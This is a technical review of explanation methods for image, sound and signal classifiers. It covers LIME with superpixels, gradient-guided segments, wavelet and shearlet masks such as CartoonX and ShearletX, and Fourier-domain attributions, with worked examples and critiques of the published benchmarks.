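
Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a popular method for scoring segments, Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME). The program cuts the picture into d segments and describes any version of it by a list z of ones and zeros, where 1 means that a segment is visible and 0 that it is greyed out. It makes many copies with randomly chosen segments hidden and records the network's output f for each. Every copy receives a weight π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original, so copies close to the original count most. The program then fits a linear model

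g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d

by making the weighted sum of the squared errors, π × (f − g)², as small as possible. To keep the result readable, it allows only a limited number of nonzero weights, and Ribeiro and colleagues used ten for photographs. These weights are the attributions.

Suppose a photograph has three segments: a dog's head, its body and the lawn. The network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. Hiding the head always lowers this by 0.6, hiding the body always lowers it by 0.2, and hiding the lawn has no effect. LIME then finds g = 0.1 + 0.6 × head + 0.2 × body, which exactly matches the network's probability for all eight combinations of visible and hidden segments.

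Now suppose the borders fall differently, so that the three segments are the left half of the face, the right half and everything else. The network outputs 1 if both halves are visible and 0 otherwise. If all copies have equal weight, the best linear model gives each half a score of 0.5, with a constant of −0.25:

| Visible parts of the face | Network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 1 | 0.75 |
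| One half | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |

The linear model is wrong by 0.25 every time. Weighting the copies by closeness changes the size of each error but doesn't remove the errors. If each hidden segment halves a copy's weight, the scores rise to 0.67, and the model gives 0.89 for the full picture, 0.22 with one half hidden and −0.44 with both hidden.

A network that needs only one half of the face, no matter which, also produces scores of 0.5 and 0.5 when the copies have equal weight. Only the constant differs (0.25 instead of −0.25), and a heatmap doesn't show the constant. The map is therefore identical to that of the network that needs both halves.

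The border causes this problem. If the whole face were one segment, a linear model would describe both networks exactly. The product x₁x₂ likewise had an interaction between pixels but none between their sum and difference.

Shi, Zhang and Fan (2019), in *Explaining the Predictions of Any Image Classifier via Decision Trees*, replaced the linear model with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on which segments are visible. A tree can exactly represent a condition such as "both halves are visible". For a photograph that a network labelled "table lamp" with probability 0.479, the linear model predicted 0.626 and the tree 0.431. However, they measured this error only on the original picture. A tree can be accurate there but inaccurate on copies with hidden segments, so the comparison doesn't test how well it captures interactions.

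### Cutting the same picture in different ways

All pixels in a segment share one score. If a 50-pixel tag lies in a 1,000-pixel segment, the map highlights all 1,000 pixels. Like the pixel map of the black sheep, a segment map cannot separate texture from shape.

The two-pixel image shows the same limit. If both pixels of (3, 2) form one segment and we hide it by making them black, the output of the edge detector x₁ − x₂ falls from 1 to 0, and so does the output of the brightness measure (x₁ + x₂)/5. Both models give the segment the same score, 1. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an even harder case, a network that labels sepia photographs "retro". It relies on a tint over the whole picture, which no choice of visible segments can describe.

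Scanned documents are useful for testing how segment borders affect an explanation, because a page has clear parts that don't depend on colour. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 16 kinds of document and used LIME to explain its decisions about invoices, budgets and forms. They changed only the segments, which came from SLIC, from Quickshift (which LIME normally uses), from grids, or from boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around the writing.

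In the table, consistency is the correlation between the rankings from repeated runs with different random copies. Fit is the share of the variation in the network's output that the linear model reproduces.

| Segments | Consistency | Fit | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
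| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and one background segment | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and a 30 by 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

The choice of segments matters, but it is less clear why. Telnoff and colleagues give much of the credit to the match between text boxes and the structure of a document. Yet the plain 4 by 4 grid, which ignores the text, was the most consistent. Much of the consistency probably comes from having few segments to score, since consistency fell in their results as the number of segments grew.

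The insertion and deletion scores are also hard to compare. With text boxes alone, the paper background apparently stays visible throughout the tests. When the background was added as a segment that the tests could black out, the insertion score dropped from 0.764 to 0.179.

Text boxes had a more convincing advantage in finding a shortcut. Many documents in this collection carry an identification code that gives away their class, and classifiers lose accuracy when someone covers it. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents and found that text boxes ranked the code first in 15. SLIC put it among the top five segments in only 5 of those 15, and in the other ten its average rank was about 39. The code is small, so SLIC tends to merge it with blank paper. (The comparison began with the successes of the text boxes, so it would miss any document where only SLIC exposed the code.)

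*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) tested more than 300 combinations of segments, sampling and scoring formulas on photographs. Its fidelity score is the network's average confidence when the least important pixels are removed first, minus its average confidence when the most important ones are removed first. With thousands of randomly altered copies of each image, the formulas of LIME, SHAP and two simpler methods all scored between 24.0 and 25.8 percentage points, and the choice of segments made a larger difference than the choice of formula. The formula mattered with only 50 copies, when LIME and SHAP scored 6.8 and the simpler methods 16.0.

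Pihlgren and Främling also got better results by fading the borders between segments, giving each pixel near a border a blend of the neighbouring segments' scores. This makes the map smoother, but the blended scores are interpolated, since nobody has measured the effect of each pixel alone.

*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared four superpixel programs on biological images and found that the highlighted areas varied strongly with the program used. The areas highlighted with Quickshift agreed least with those that people had marked, and the areas highlighted with Compact-Watershed agreed most. With *LIMEcraft* (2021), users can outline the regions themselves, which avoids borders that ignore the objects or shift when the image is noisy. This makes the map easier to read, but users are likely to outline the things they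 already suspect.

### Borders that follow the network

XRAI (Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2019) reduces the dependence on any single set of borders. *SWAG* (Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, 2021) describes how XRAI segments the image several times, so that the segments overlap, and widens each segment by five pixels to include the edges of objects. A face that one segmentation splits in two may lie whole inside a segment from another. XRAI then scores the segments with Integrated Gradients. The regions stay readable because they still follow colours, but the network does not influence where the borders fall.

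Hartley and colleagues wanted it to have some. Their method, SWAG, starts with a score for every pixel from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Each segment receives the average score of its pixels. To draw the segments, they added a third term to the SLIC distance:

D = √((d_c/w_c)² + (d_s/w_s)² + (d_g/w_g)²)

where d_g is the difference in gradient score. Two white pixels can now fall into different segments if the network is sensitive to only one of them. Another version leaves out colour altogether. These are the deletion scores on ImageNet photographs for a standard network, ResNet-50, where lower is better:

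| Borders drawn from | LIME | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.126 | 0.119 |
| Colours and gradients | 0.108 | 0.109 |
| Gradients | 0.099 | 0.095 |

The LIME column is the better evidence. LIME scores segments by hiding them, so the gradients affected only the segment borders, and the explanations still improved. In the same test, XRAI scored 0.137 and took about 31 seconds per image, compared with less than 0.2 seconds for SWAG.

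The map of single pixels from guided backpropagation did better still, at 0.074. But the order reversed in a test that deletes the highlighted areas, trains a new network on the damaged pictures and measures its accuracy, where lower is again better. On photographs of birds, the pixel map scored 0.231 and the three versions of SWAG scored between 0.172 and 0.179. This is probably because deleting scattered pixels disturbs the original network but leaves enough of the bird for a new one to learn from.

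Borders drawn from gradients are harder to read because they may not follow anything visible. They also carry over any faults in the gradient map, which SWAG uses again for the scores. SWAG's performance depends heavily on the kind of gradient. With colour-based segments and ordinary gradients, it scored 0.190 on ResNet-50, no better than the 0.188 from an edge filter that doesn't involve the network.

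Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, changed the classifier instead. One network takes the whole image and gives each of about 100 SLIC segments a probability of staying visible. The program blacks out the segments that are not kept, and a second network classifies what remains. Training rewards correct labels and penalises showing more than a set share of the image. In use, the program raises that share step by step until the classifier reaches a chosen level of certainty.

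On photographs of ten everyday classes, including beds, clocks and trains, this system was right 89.5% of the time with about 40% of the image visible. An ordinary classifier given the whole image scored 89.4%. On ImageNet, the system scored 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for the ordinary classifier.

Vandenhirtz and Vogt also show why selecting single pixels would explain little. They trained a classifier on small photographs with 20% of the pixels visible, evenly spaced, and its accuracy fell only from 95.8% to 94.6%. A mask can therefore hide most of the pixels and leave the picture's content almost intact, whereas hiding whole segments removes parts of the scene.

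This method has a stronger claim to fidelity than LIME, because the hidden segments never reach the classifier. However, the selector has access to the whole image, so it could learn to encode the label in the pattern of segments it leaves visible. Earlier researchers raised this concern about such systems. The explanation also applies only to the new classifier, so it can't explain a network already in use.

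### How little of the picture keeps the label

The segments with the highest LIME scores may not be enough to preserve a network's confidence in its prediction. Chowdhury and Dubey (2026), in *MOXIE*, cut images of blood cells and skin lesions into about 100 segments, kept the five with the highest LIME scores and blacked out the rest. In 76% to 80% of the blood-cell images, the network's confidence changed by more than 0.9. For one skin lesion, it fell from 0.99 to almost zero. A program that searched for better combinations needed a quarter to a third of the segments to restore that confidence to between 0.70 and 0.78, and the segments it selected included skin around the lesion.

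LIME's scores may still accurately estimate the effect of hiding segments from a mostly visible picture, whereas this test uses pictures that are about 95% black. The black areas also affect the network's output. The network labelled 38 of the 50 skin images as ordinary moles, and it stayed almost fully confident with only about 1% of the image visible, probably because it gives that label to nearly black pictures anyway.

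Chowdhury and Dubey found that counting segments without considering their area is a misleading way to measure the size of an explanation. Programs that make segments of unequal size seemed to give the most compact explanations by this measure, but three large segments can cover more of the picture than ten small ones.

Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, measured an explanation's size by its area and controlled how often it preserved the network's label. They took pixel scores from an existing method and, for each image in a calibration set, found the highest threshold that kept enough pixels to preserve the label. They then chose a single threshold low enough for 95% of those images and applied it to new ones. This is a form of conformal prediction, which uses past cases to set the error rate for future ones. In the superpixel version, a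 whole SLIC segment is kept if enough of its pixels pass the threshold.

The table gives the results with FastSHAP, which uses a trained network to estimate SHAP scores quickly. A good explanation keeps a small area and preserves the label about 95% of the time.

| Images | Pixels: area kept | Pixels: label preserved | Superpixels: area kept | Superpixels: label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of animal | 30.2% | 86.9% | 24.4% | 93.0% |
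| Ten ImageNet classes | 37.4% | 84.8% | 36.7% | 96.0% |
| Breeds of pet | 82.3% | 87.6% | 56.6% | 90.5% |
| Dogs and cats | 18.9% | 88.7% | 36.1% | 94.9% |

Superpixels did better on both measures in the first three rows. For dogs and cats, the pixel regions were about half the size but preserved the label less often.

These measures reward the smallest region that is enough to keep the label. They don't test whether the scores rank the evidence correctly, or whether the network relied on that region when it had the whole image. Superpixels also have an advantage because they keep low-scoring pixels next to high-scoring ones. The network then receives intact patches instead of scattered dots, which are unlike its training images. The classifier that Vandenhirtz and Vogt trained on evenly spaced pixels handled such input well. The results therefore support using superpixels to give an ordinary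 network a reduced image, but they are weaker evidence that superpixels match the features it uses.

### Regions with names

Segments can also help find shortcuts that recur across many images. SpRAy groups saliency maps by position, so it may miss a logo whose position varies between images. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, instead group saliency scores by the name of the region. A segmentation model finds regions that match a list of words, such as "eyes", "mane" and "stripes". Hinns and Martens then average the saliency map within each region and rank the regions by the absolute value of that average. They call the result a segment attribution table, and combine the tables from many images to see which names usually rank highest.

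To test the method, they trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. They then measured the watermark's average rank among twelve named regions, where 1 is the most important:

| Training zebras with a watermark | Average rank of the watermark |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 |
| 10% | 9.7 |
| 15% | 5.0 |
| 20% | 3.9 |
| 25% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.9 |

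At 25%, the watermark already ranked above the eyes, although adding it to the test images changed accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily have missed the shortcut.

Clark and colleagues found that a conspicuous watermark scores highly even in networks that never learned to use it, but in Hinns and Martens's results it ranked near the bottom for such networks. Part of the difference may come from how they handled signs. Clark and colleagues dropped the sign of each pixel's score before averaging, while Hinns and Martens averaged first and then dropped the sign. When the two-pixel image brightens from (3, 2) to (4, 3), the average size of the edge detector's scores rises from 2.5 to 3.5, but their signed average stays at 0.5. The disadvantage of keeping signs while averaging is that strong evidence for and against a label can cancel out within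 a region, making the region look unimportant.

Hinns and Martens also studied photographs of actions in typical settings, such as climbing on rock and diving under water. They compared a network trained on these pictures with one whose training also included other settings. The person ranked higher for the second network in all three actions they show, but ranked first in only one of the six tables.

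The method depends on the right region names. Hinns and Martens started with names that ChatGPT suggested, edited them, and added "watermark" for the zebra test because they knew it was there. The segmentation model can also propose regions without a list, but it would probably have labelled the blue bands that SpRAy exposed in the aeroplane pictures as sky.

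## Wavelets and shearlets: separating fine texture from coarse shape

A segment around a zebra has one score, which cannot show whether a network relied on the stripes or on the shape of the body. Wavelets divide an image by size of detail as well as by position, so the stripes and the body's shape become separate features with their own scores, even though they occupy the same pixels.

### Contrast at one place, size and orientation

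A wavelet is a small pattern of light and dark that averages to zero. Its coefficient measures how strongly the image contains that pattern at one spot. The simplest kind is the Haar wavelet. Take a block of four pixels, with values of 9 and 1 in the top row and 7 and 3 in the bottom row. One level of the Haar transform replaces these values with four others:

overall brightness = (9 + 1 + 7 + 3)/2 = 10

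left minus right = (9 − 1 + 7 − 3)/2 = 6

top minus bottom = (9 + 1 − 7 − 3)/2 = 0

diagonal contrast = (9 − 1 − 7 + 3)/2 = 2

The block is much brighter on the left than on the right, but its top and bottom are equally bright. Adding the four patterns together recovers every pixel. For example, the top left pixel is (10 + 6 + 0 + 2)/2 = 9.

The program does this for every block. It then treats the brightness values as a smaller image and repeats the step, which measures contrasts across areas twice as wide. A grey image of 256 by 256 pixels gives 65,536 coefficients, the same as its number of pixels, and three quarters of them describe the finest contrasts. These wavelets form a basis in the strict sense, so moving from pixels to wavelets redistributes a complete attribution without changing its total.

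The transform can separate two patterns that occupy the same pixels. For example, the four-pixel row (9, 7, 3, 1) is a step from 8 down to 2 plus a ripple that alternately adds and subtracts 1. Removing the finest contrasts leaves only the step, (8, 8, 2, 2). Removing the coarse contrast between the two halves leaves only the ripple around the row's average of 5, (6, 4, 6, 4). Keeping or deleting whole pixels can't achieve either result, because every pixel contains part of both patterns.

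### Finding a small part that keeps the prediction

Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, used this property in a method called CartoonX. It searches for a small set of wavelet coefficients that is enough to preserve a network's output. Each coefficient h has a mask value m between 0 and 1. The program replaces h with

m × h + (1 − m) × v

where v is random noise, rebuilds the image and runs the network on it. It then adjusts the mask to make the following sum as small as possible:

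average change in the network's output + λ × (sum of the mask values)

The first term is small if the prediction changes little, and the second is small if the mask keeps little. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Coarse coefficients are usually much larger than fine ones, so the program matches the noise to the average and spread of the coefficients at each scale. Kolek and colleagues chose noise rather than realistic content from a generative model because such content might restore the evidence that the mask had removed.

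CartoonX's search resembles image compression, but it keeps the wavelet coefficients that preserve the network's output instead of the largest ones, which preserve the look of the picture. A few wavelet coefficients tend to rebuild an image with smooth areas and clear borders, like a cartoon, whereas a few pixels form a scatter of dots. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) compares the two kinds of explanation and describes the cartoons as easier to interpret, a judgement made by looking at the pictures.

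The choice of features can also determine whether a small mask exists. Kolek and colleagues imagine a classifier of points on a plane whose output depends on a point's direction from the origin but hardly on its distance. If the features are horizontal and vertical coordinates, randomising either one changes the output, so the mask has to keep both. If the features are angle and distance, the mask can drop the distance.

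CartoonX preserved outputs better than pixel methods while using fewer coefficients. However, one coefficient can describe a pattern that covers thousands of pixels, so counting coefficients favours wavelets.

### Shearlets and a penalty on visible area

CartoonX explanations often contain blurry patches that are hard to interpret. The penalty on the mask probably contributes to this, because a coefficient costs the same whether its pattern covers 4 pixels or 4,096. In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022), Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues added a second penalty, on how much of the picture remains visible. The program now looks for the mask that maximises

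average class probability − λ₁ × (sum of the mask values) − λ₂ × (sum of the explanation's pixel values, ignoring signs)

This version, called WaveletX, removed the blurry patches, but wavelets still represent slanted or curved edges inefficiently. The usual ones have only three orientations and roughly square patterns, so a long edge requires many small wavelets.

Shearlets are longer, thinner patterns that can follow such an edge. If the side of the image has length 1, a shearlet of width a is about √a long. A shearlet of width 1/100 is therefore about 1/10 long, so an edge across the whole image takes roughly 10 shearlets, compared with 100 wavelets of the same width. To match the direction of the edge, the transform shears the pattern, sliding each row sideways in proportion to its height.

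ShearletX runs the same search as WaveletX but with shearlets, and its explanations have crisper edges. It uses many more features, with 49 sets of coefficients that are each the size of the image. Shearlets are therefore not strictly a basis. Many different combinations of them can describe the same image, and removing one shearlet can leave much of its pattern in others that overlap it. An explanation took about 54 seconds with ShearletX, 8 with WaveletX and 0.3 with pixel Integrated Gradients.

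In a photograph of a child playing a harp, ShearletX kept the harp and dropped the child, which indicates that the network can recognise a harp without a player. Kolek and colleagues also explained two mistakes, where a network labelled some hangers "crab" and a soccer ball "iron". The explanations showed a crab-like shape among the edges of the hangers and an iron-like shape among those of the ball.

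### Edges that were never in the image

The crab is useful evidence only if the mask revealed it rather than created it. A pixel mask with fractional values can create almost any pattern. Applied to the flat row (5, 5, 5, 5), the mask (1, 0.2, 1, 0.2) produces (5, 1, 5, 1), a ripple that wasn't in the image. In one test by Kolek and colleagues, an unrestricted pixel mask turned a photograph of a barn into an imaginary barn with different edges. Forcing the mask to vary smoothly prevents this, but a smooth mask can't separate nearby patterns, such as the harp and the child.

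Masking wavelet or shearlet coefficients gives some protection against creating new edges. In a flat row of pixels, the coefficients that measure contrast are all zero, and they stay zero whatever the mask. Kolek and colleagues extend this idea in a proof for ideal images with unlimited detail. As the scale becomes finer, coefficients shrink slowly near a sharp edge and quickly in smooth areas. A mask can reduce coefficients but can't make them shrink more slowly, so it can't create a new edge.

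Digital images have a finest scale, where the proof no longer applies exactly. Removing the finest Haar contrasts from the gentle ramp (1, 2, 3, 4) leaves (1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5). The largest step between neighbours has doubled from 1 to 2, and an edge detector might well mark it. Haar is a bad case because its patterns have hard borders, but the example shows why the researchers also needed to measure the effect. They defined

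hallucination score = (edge pixels in the explanation that are not edges in the image) / (edge pixels in the image)

For an image with 10,000 edge pixels, 100 false ones give a score of 0.01. On 500 ImageNet photographs, unrestricted pixel masks scored extremely high, while smooth masks scored close to zero. WaveletX and ShearletX scored moderately higher than smooth masks on average, but their worst scores were far lower than those of unrestricted masks. Kolek and colleagues observe that a score of around 0.01 means very few visible false edges, and conclude that both methods are resistant to the problem. They used an edge detector built on shearlets because it found edges more reliably than a standard detector, but an unrelated one would have been a more independent check.

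The conciseness-preciseness score measures how much of the prediction an explanation keeps for its size:

score = (share of the class probability retained) / (share of the image's information retained)

An explanation that keeps 90% of the probability with 10% of the information scores 9. The researchers measured information in three ways. The first is the entropy of each method's own features, which measures how widely the image's content is spread over them. The second adds up the sizes of those features' coefficients. The third adds up pixel values, whatever features the method uses. ShearletX beat WaveletX and smooth pixel masks on all three. Its advantage over smooth masks also held for a second network and for masks that covered 5%, 10% or 20% of the image.

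The pixel measure gives the fairest comparison because it treats all the methods alike, but it still favoured ShearletX, whose search directly penalises the measure's denominator, whereas the smooth masks had to fill a fixed area. A mask that keeps 20% of the total pixel value scores only 5 even if it preserves the full probability.

The ratio can also favor an explanation that preserves less of the prediction. An explanation that keeps half of the probability with 2% of the information scores 25, while one that keeps all of the probability with 5% of the information scores 20. The results are therefore good evidence that ShearletX produces small pictures with little invented structure, but weaker evidence that these pictures contain what the network used in the full image.

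### Scoring every wavelet with gradients

An optimised mask separates the features it keeps from those it drops, but doesn't rank them properly within each group. The Wavelet Attribution Method of Kasmi and colleagues scores every wavelet coefficient by backpropagating the gradient of the output through the inverse wavelet transform. They tested two ways to make this gradient less erratic.

One version adds random noise to the image several times and averages the resulting gradients, as the pixel method SmoothGrad does. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies rapid variations in a function and that averaging over altered inputs dampens them. These are variations in the output as the input changes, not fine detail in the picture. For example, a term such as 0.01 × sin(100x) never adds more than 0.01 to the output, but its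 slope can reach 1. The paper also shows that a related method, which squares the gradients before averaging, can give contradictory explanations when the user changes its settings. The amount of noise is therefore another choice that can affect the explanation.

The other version applies Integrated Gradients to the wavelet coefficients, with zero as the baseline. Kasmi and colleagues write that completeness requires a smooth wavelet, which would exclude Haar. That restriction seems unnecessary for digital images, because each pixel is also a weighted sum of Haar coefficients.

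They recommend the smoothed version for finding important places within a scale and the path version for comparing scales. In one picture of an elephant, the network used fine texture, medium-sized contours and coarse edges around the trunk and ears.

The scores at each scale add up to an estimate of how much the network relies on that scale. Kasmi and colleagues averaged these totals over 1,000 ImageNet photographs for an ordinary network and three adversarially trained ones, which had learned from images altered to fool them. The adversarially trained networks relied more on coarse scales. Earlier researchers had reached similar conclusions by filtering frequencies out of images, which supports the method.

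Differences between networks are easier to trust than any one network's profile. The path version multiplies each gradient by its coefficient, so the large coarse coefficients tend to get large scores in any network. When Kasmi and colleagues reset a network's layers to their untrained values, the path scores changed less than the smoothed ones did. They attribute this to a bias toward coarse patterns, present even in untrained networks, but the coefficients' sizes may also have contributed.

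Scales are especially easy to interpret in aerial photographs because they correspond to distances on the ground. At 20 centimetres per pixel, the finest wavelets describe details of 20 to 40 centimetres. Kasmi and colleagues examined a network that found a solar panel in one image but missed the same panel in a cleaner image from another source. The wavelet scores suggested that the network had relied on fine background noise in the first image. Adding similar noise to the second image would test this.

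### Different features, different deletions

Kasmi and colleagues also ran insertion and deletion tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 400 sound recordings. For sounds, the comparison methods scored a mel-spectrogram, a picture with time along one side and pitch along the other, as Kasmi and colleagues state in the first version of their work. Higher is better for insertion, and lower is better for deletion:

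| Method | Images: insertion | Images: deletion | Sounds: insertion | Sounds: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.267 | 0.047 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.251 | 0.067 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.364 | 0.303 | 0.274 | 0.201 |
| Wavelets, path version | 0.419 | 0.049 | 0.436 | 0.260 |
| Wavelets, smoothed version | 0.447 | 0.097 | 0.449 | 0.252 |

The main published table swaps the two wavelet insertion scores for images. The figures above follow the appendix and match the published differences between insertion and deletion. For Integrated Gradients on sounds, the published difference is 0.264, but the separate scores give 0.267 − 0.047 = 0.220, so they are a safer guide.

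Wavelets did best on both image tests, while Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score on sounds. But the deletion test apparently did not remove the same features for every method. For the wavelet method, the appendix defines the deleted features as wavelet coefficients, which the test sets to zero. It doesn't specify what was deleted for the other image methods, but it describes the original test as removing pixels, so it was probably pixels.

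If so, the scores combine the quality of each ranking with the effect of removing each kind of feature. For example, a ranking could ignore the network and insert the coarsest wavelets first. In a 256 by 256 image, the first 4,096 of the 65,536 coefficients, or about 6%, would give a complete copy of the picture at a quarter of the original resolution. Inserting the same share of pixels would leave about 94% of the picture missing, however good the ranking. Picard and colleagues found that insertion favours methods that move away from the unnatural starting images in the fewest steps, and coarse wavelets are well suited to this.

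Ranking the wavelet coefficients by size, without using the network, would show how much of the advantage comes from the features themselves, but Kasmi and colleagues report no such control. They also found that a mask could remove up to 90% of the coefficients without lowering the class score. This may also be partly due to the features, since image compression discards most coefficients with little visible damage.

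Pixel Integrated Gradients was also a weak baseline. Ranking pixels at random would on average give the same score for insertion and deletion, because inserting a random half of the pixels produces much the same picture as deleting a random half. Across four networks, Integrated Gradients averaged 0.150 for insertion and 0.149 for deletion, so its ranking was apparently no better than chance by this measure. Grad-CAM, which averaged 0.406 and 0.299, is a more useful comparison.

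Other tests gave mixed results. μ-Fidelity removes random sets of features and measures the correlation between their total score and the fall in the output. A correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the falls, so this test should give less of an advantage to features whose removal does more damage. Pixel Integrated Gradients averaged 0.228 on μ-Fidelity, compared with 0.213 for the smoothed wavelet version and 0.171 for the path version. The wavelet methods did better in a test of location, which involves no deletion. For one network, their highest score fell on the right object in about 60% of cases, compared with 48% for Grad-CAM.

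The sound experiments show how much the choice of features matters. When Kasmi and colleagues used the path version to score the spectrogram instead of wavelet coefficients, its insertion score fell from 0.436 to 0.168, while its deletion score, where lower is better, improved from 0.260 to 0.168. They cite the higher accuracy with wavelets as a reason to use them, but some of the change may come from deleting different features. On a second collection, of city sounds, the wavelet path version did worse than Integrated Gradients on both insertion (0.591 against 0.732) and deletion (0.666 against 0.581).

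Kolek and colleagues compared ShearletX with other methods in both ways on 50 photographs. In the first comparison, they deleted shearlet coefficients for ShearletX and pixels for the other methods. On insertion, the class probability initially rose fastest for ShearletX, but it collapsed as they added the remaining coefficients in arbitrary order. In the second, they ranked pixels by their brightness in the ShearletX explanation and deleted pixels for every method. ShearletX had the best insertion curves on two of three networks, but not the best deletion curves. The second comparison is better evidence for the explanations because it used the same kind of feature for every method.

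Another option is to use wavelets only to define what removing a region means. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) replaces a region's pixels with the average colours of large blocks. For suitable image sizes, this removes the fine Haar contrasts and keeps the coarse ones. The scores still belong to regions of the image, so a reader can compare them with other maps. On tissue slides with billions of pixels, the method located tumours with an average score of 0.949, where 0.5 is chance, and needed a median of only 176 network runs. However, a plain blue sky looks the same after its "removal", so a network that relies on the sky's colour would seem not to use it.

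### Choosing the wavelet

Using wavelets also requires choosing which kind. Kasmi and colleagues recommend Haar wavelets for sharp changes and grid-like objects, and used them for the solar panels. Daubechies wavelets are smoother and bring out gradual patterns and fine texture, while biorthogonal wavelets emphasise curves and contours. The explanation for the same network and photograph can therefore be in terms of edges or texture, depending on the wavelet.

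The importance of a given scale at a given location depends at least somewhat on the wavelet, although Kasmi and colleagues maintain that it does not. Suppose a model computes the rise from the first to the last pixel of the ramp (1, 2, 3, 4), which is 3. With the Haar wavelet, the coarse contrast accounts for 2 of this and the finest contrasts for 1. Most Daubechies wavelets give a coefficient of zero wherever brightness changes at a constant rate, so they would assign nothing to the finest scale if the ramp were part of a longer one.

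The published test of which wavelet to use is hard to interpret. On images, Haar, Daubechies and biorthogonal wavelets all scored 0.422 on insertion and 0.078 on deletion, and Kasmi and colleagues state that the scores agree to eight decimal places. They explain that all three wavelets rebuild the same image. That is true of the complete set of coefficients, but a partial set gives a blocky picture with Haar and a smoother one with Daubechies, and a network would be very unlikely to respond identically to both. Either the test did not remove each wavelet's own coefficients, or the setting for the wavelet had no effect. On sounds, the scores differed slightly, with insertion between 0.438 and 0.446.

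## Frequencies: explaining sound, heart signals and images

A wavelet has a rough position and a rough scale. The Fourier transform describes a signal as a sum of waves that run through its whole length and so have no position. This suits sound and heart recordings, where a single sample means even less to a person than a single pixel. If a second of speech is recorded as 8,000 samples, nobody can say what the 3,000th stands for, but a wave at 120 cycles per second (120 hertz, or Hz) could be the pitch of a man's voice.

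### Tones, clicks and phase

For a recording of N samples, the discrete Fourier transform finds an amplitude r and a phase φ for each wave such that

xₙ = (1/√N) Σₖ rₖ cos(2πkn/N + φₖ)

Wave k completes k cycles over the recording. Its amplitude is its strength, and its phase sets where its peaks fall. The wave with k = 0 is flat and represents the average of the samples. For example, a click in a four-sample recording, (4, 0, 0, 0), is the sum of three waves:

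(1, 1, 1, 1) + (2, 0, −2, 0) + (1, −1, 1, −1)

The waves add up at the first sample and cancel at the others.

Suppose a classifier detects one pure tone, the fastest of these waves. It adds the first and third samples, subtracts the second and fourth, and divides by 4, so its output for (1, −1, 1, −1) is 1. Gradient times input gives every sample a score of 1/4. When the same method scores frequencies instead of samples, the tone scores 1 and the other waves score 0. With 8,000 samples, each sample would score 1/8,000, and the time map would be flat and would not show the pitch.

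A click detector that returns the first sample is the reverse case. For the input (4, 0, 0, 0), the time scores are 4, 0, 0 and 0, while the scores for the three waves are 1, 2 and 1.

If the click comes one sample later, the waves keep their strengths but slide along:

(1, 1, 1, 1) + (0, 2, 0, −2) + (−1, 1, −1, 1)

The click's position is therefore in the phases. The transform keeps the phases, but a frequency map usually has only one score per wave. A detector for the later click would again give scores of 1, 2 and 1, so the two maps would be identical.

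A model can also use evidence from both time and frequency. In *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025) trained networks on artificial time series that contained a short distinctive shape, a dominant frequency or both. For a series with both, the time map highlighted the shape and the frequency map highlighted the frequency, although both maps explained the same prediction by the same network.

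Rezaei and colleagues propose a test for such cases based on the uncertainty principle. If a signal of N samples has N_t nonzero samples and N_f nonzero Fourier coefficients, then N_t × N_f is at least N. The product is 4 × 1 for the four-sample tone and 1 × 4 for the click (its middle wave takes up two coefficients). If the numbers of nonzero entries in two maps multiply to less than N, the maps cannot be the time and frequency versions of one signal, so Rezaei and colleagues conclude that they represent different features.

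The results only partly support this. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. With this method and one network, 76% of the series with both features broke the bound in one class, but none did in the other. With LIME, 78% to 100% of the series with only one feature broke it for two of the networks. LIME's scores are probably too concentrated in both domains whatever the signal contains. A broken bound is a reason to look at both maps, but it doesn't prove that the model uses two features.

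The short-time Fourier transform cuts the recording into windows and transforms each one separately, so an explanation can give a score to each frequency in each window. At 8,000 samples per second, a window of 800 samples lasts a tenth of a second and separates frequencies 10 Hz apart. Halving the window locates a sound more precisely in time but doubles the spacing to 20 Hz.

### An inverse transform in front of the network

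Most networks for sound take samples as input, not frequencies. Vielhaben and colleagues add a virtual inspection layer before the network's first layer to turn Fourier coefficients back into samples. The network still receives the same samples, so its outputs don't change, but the coefficients are now inputs that a saliency method can score.

With LRP, the program only has to pass the relevance back one more step. It divides each sample's relevance among the waves in proportion to what they contribute to that sample, so the total relevance is the same in time and in frequency.

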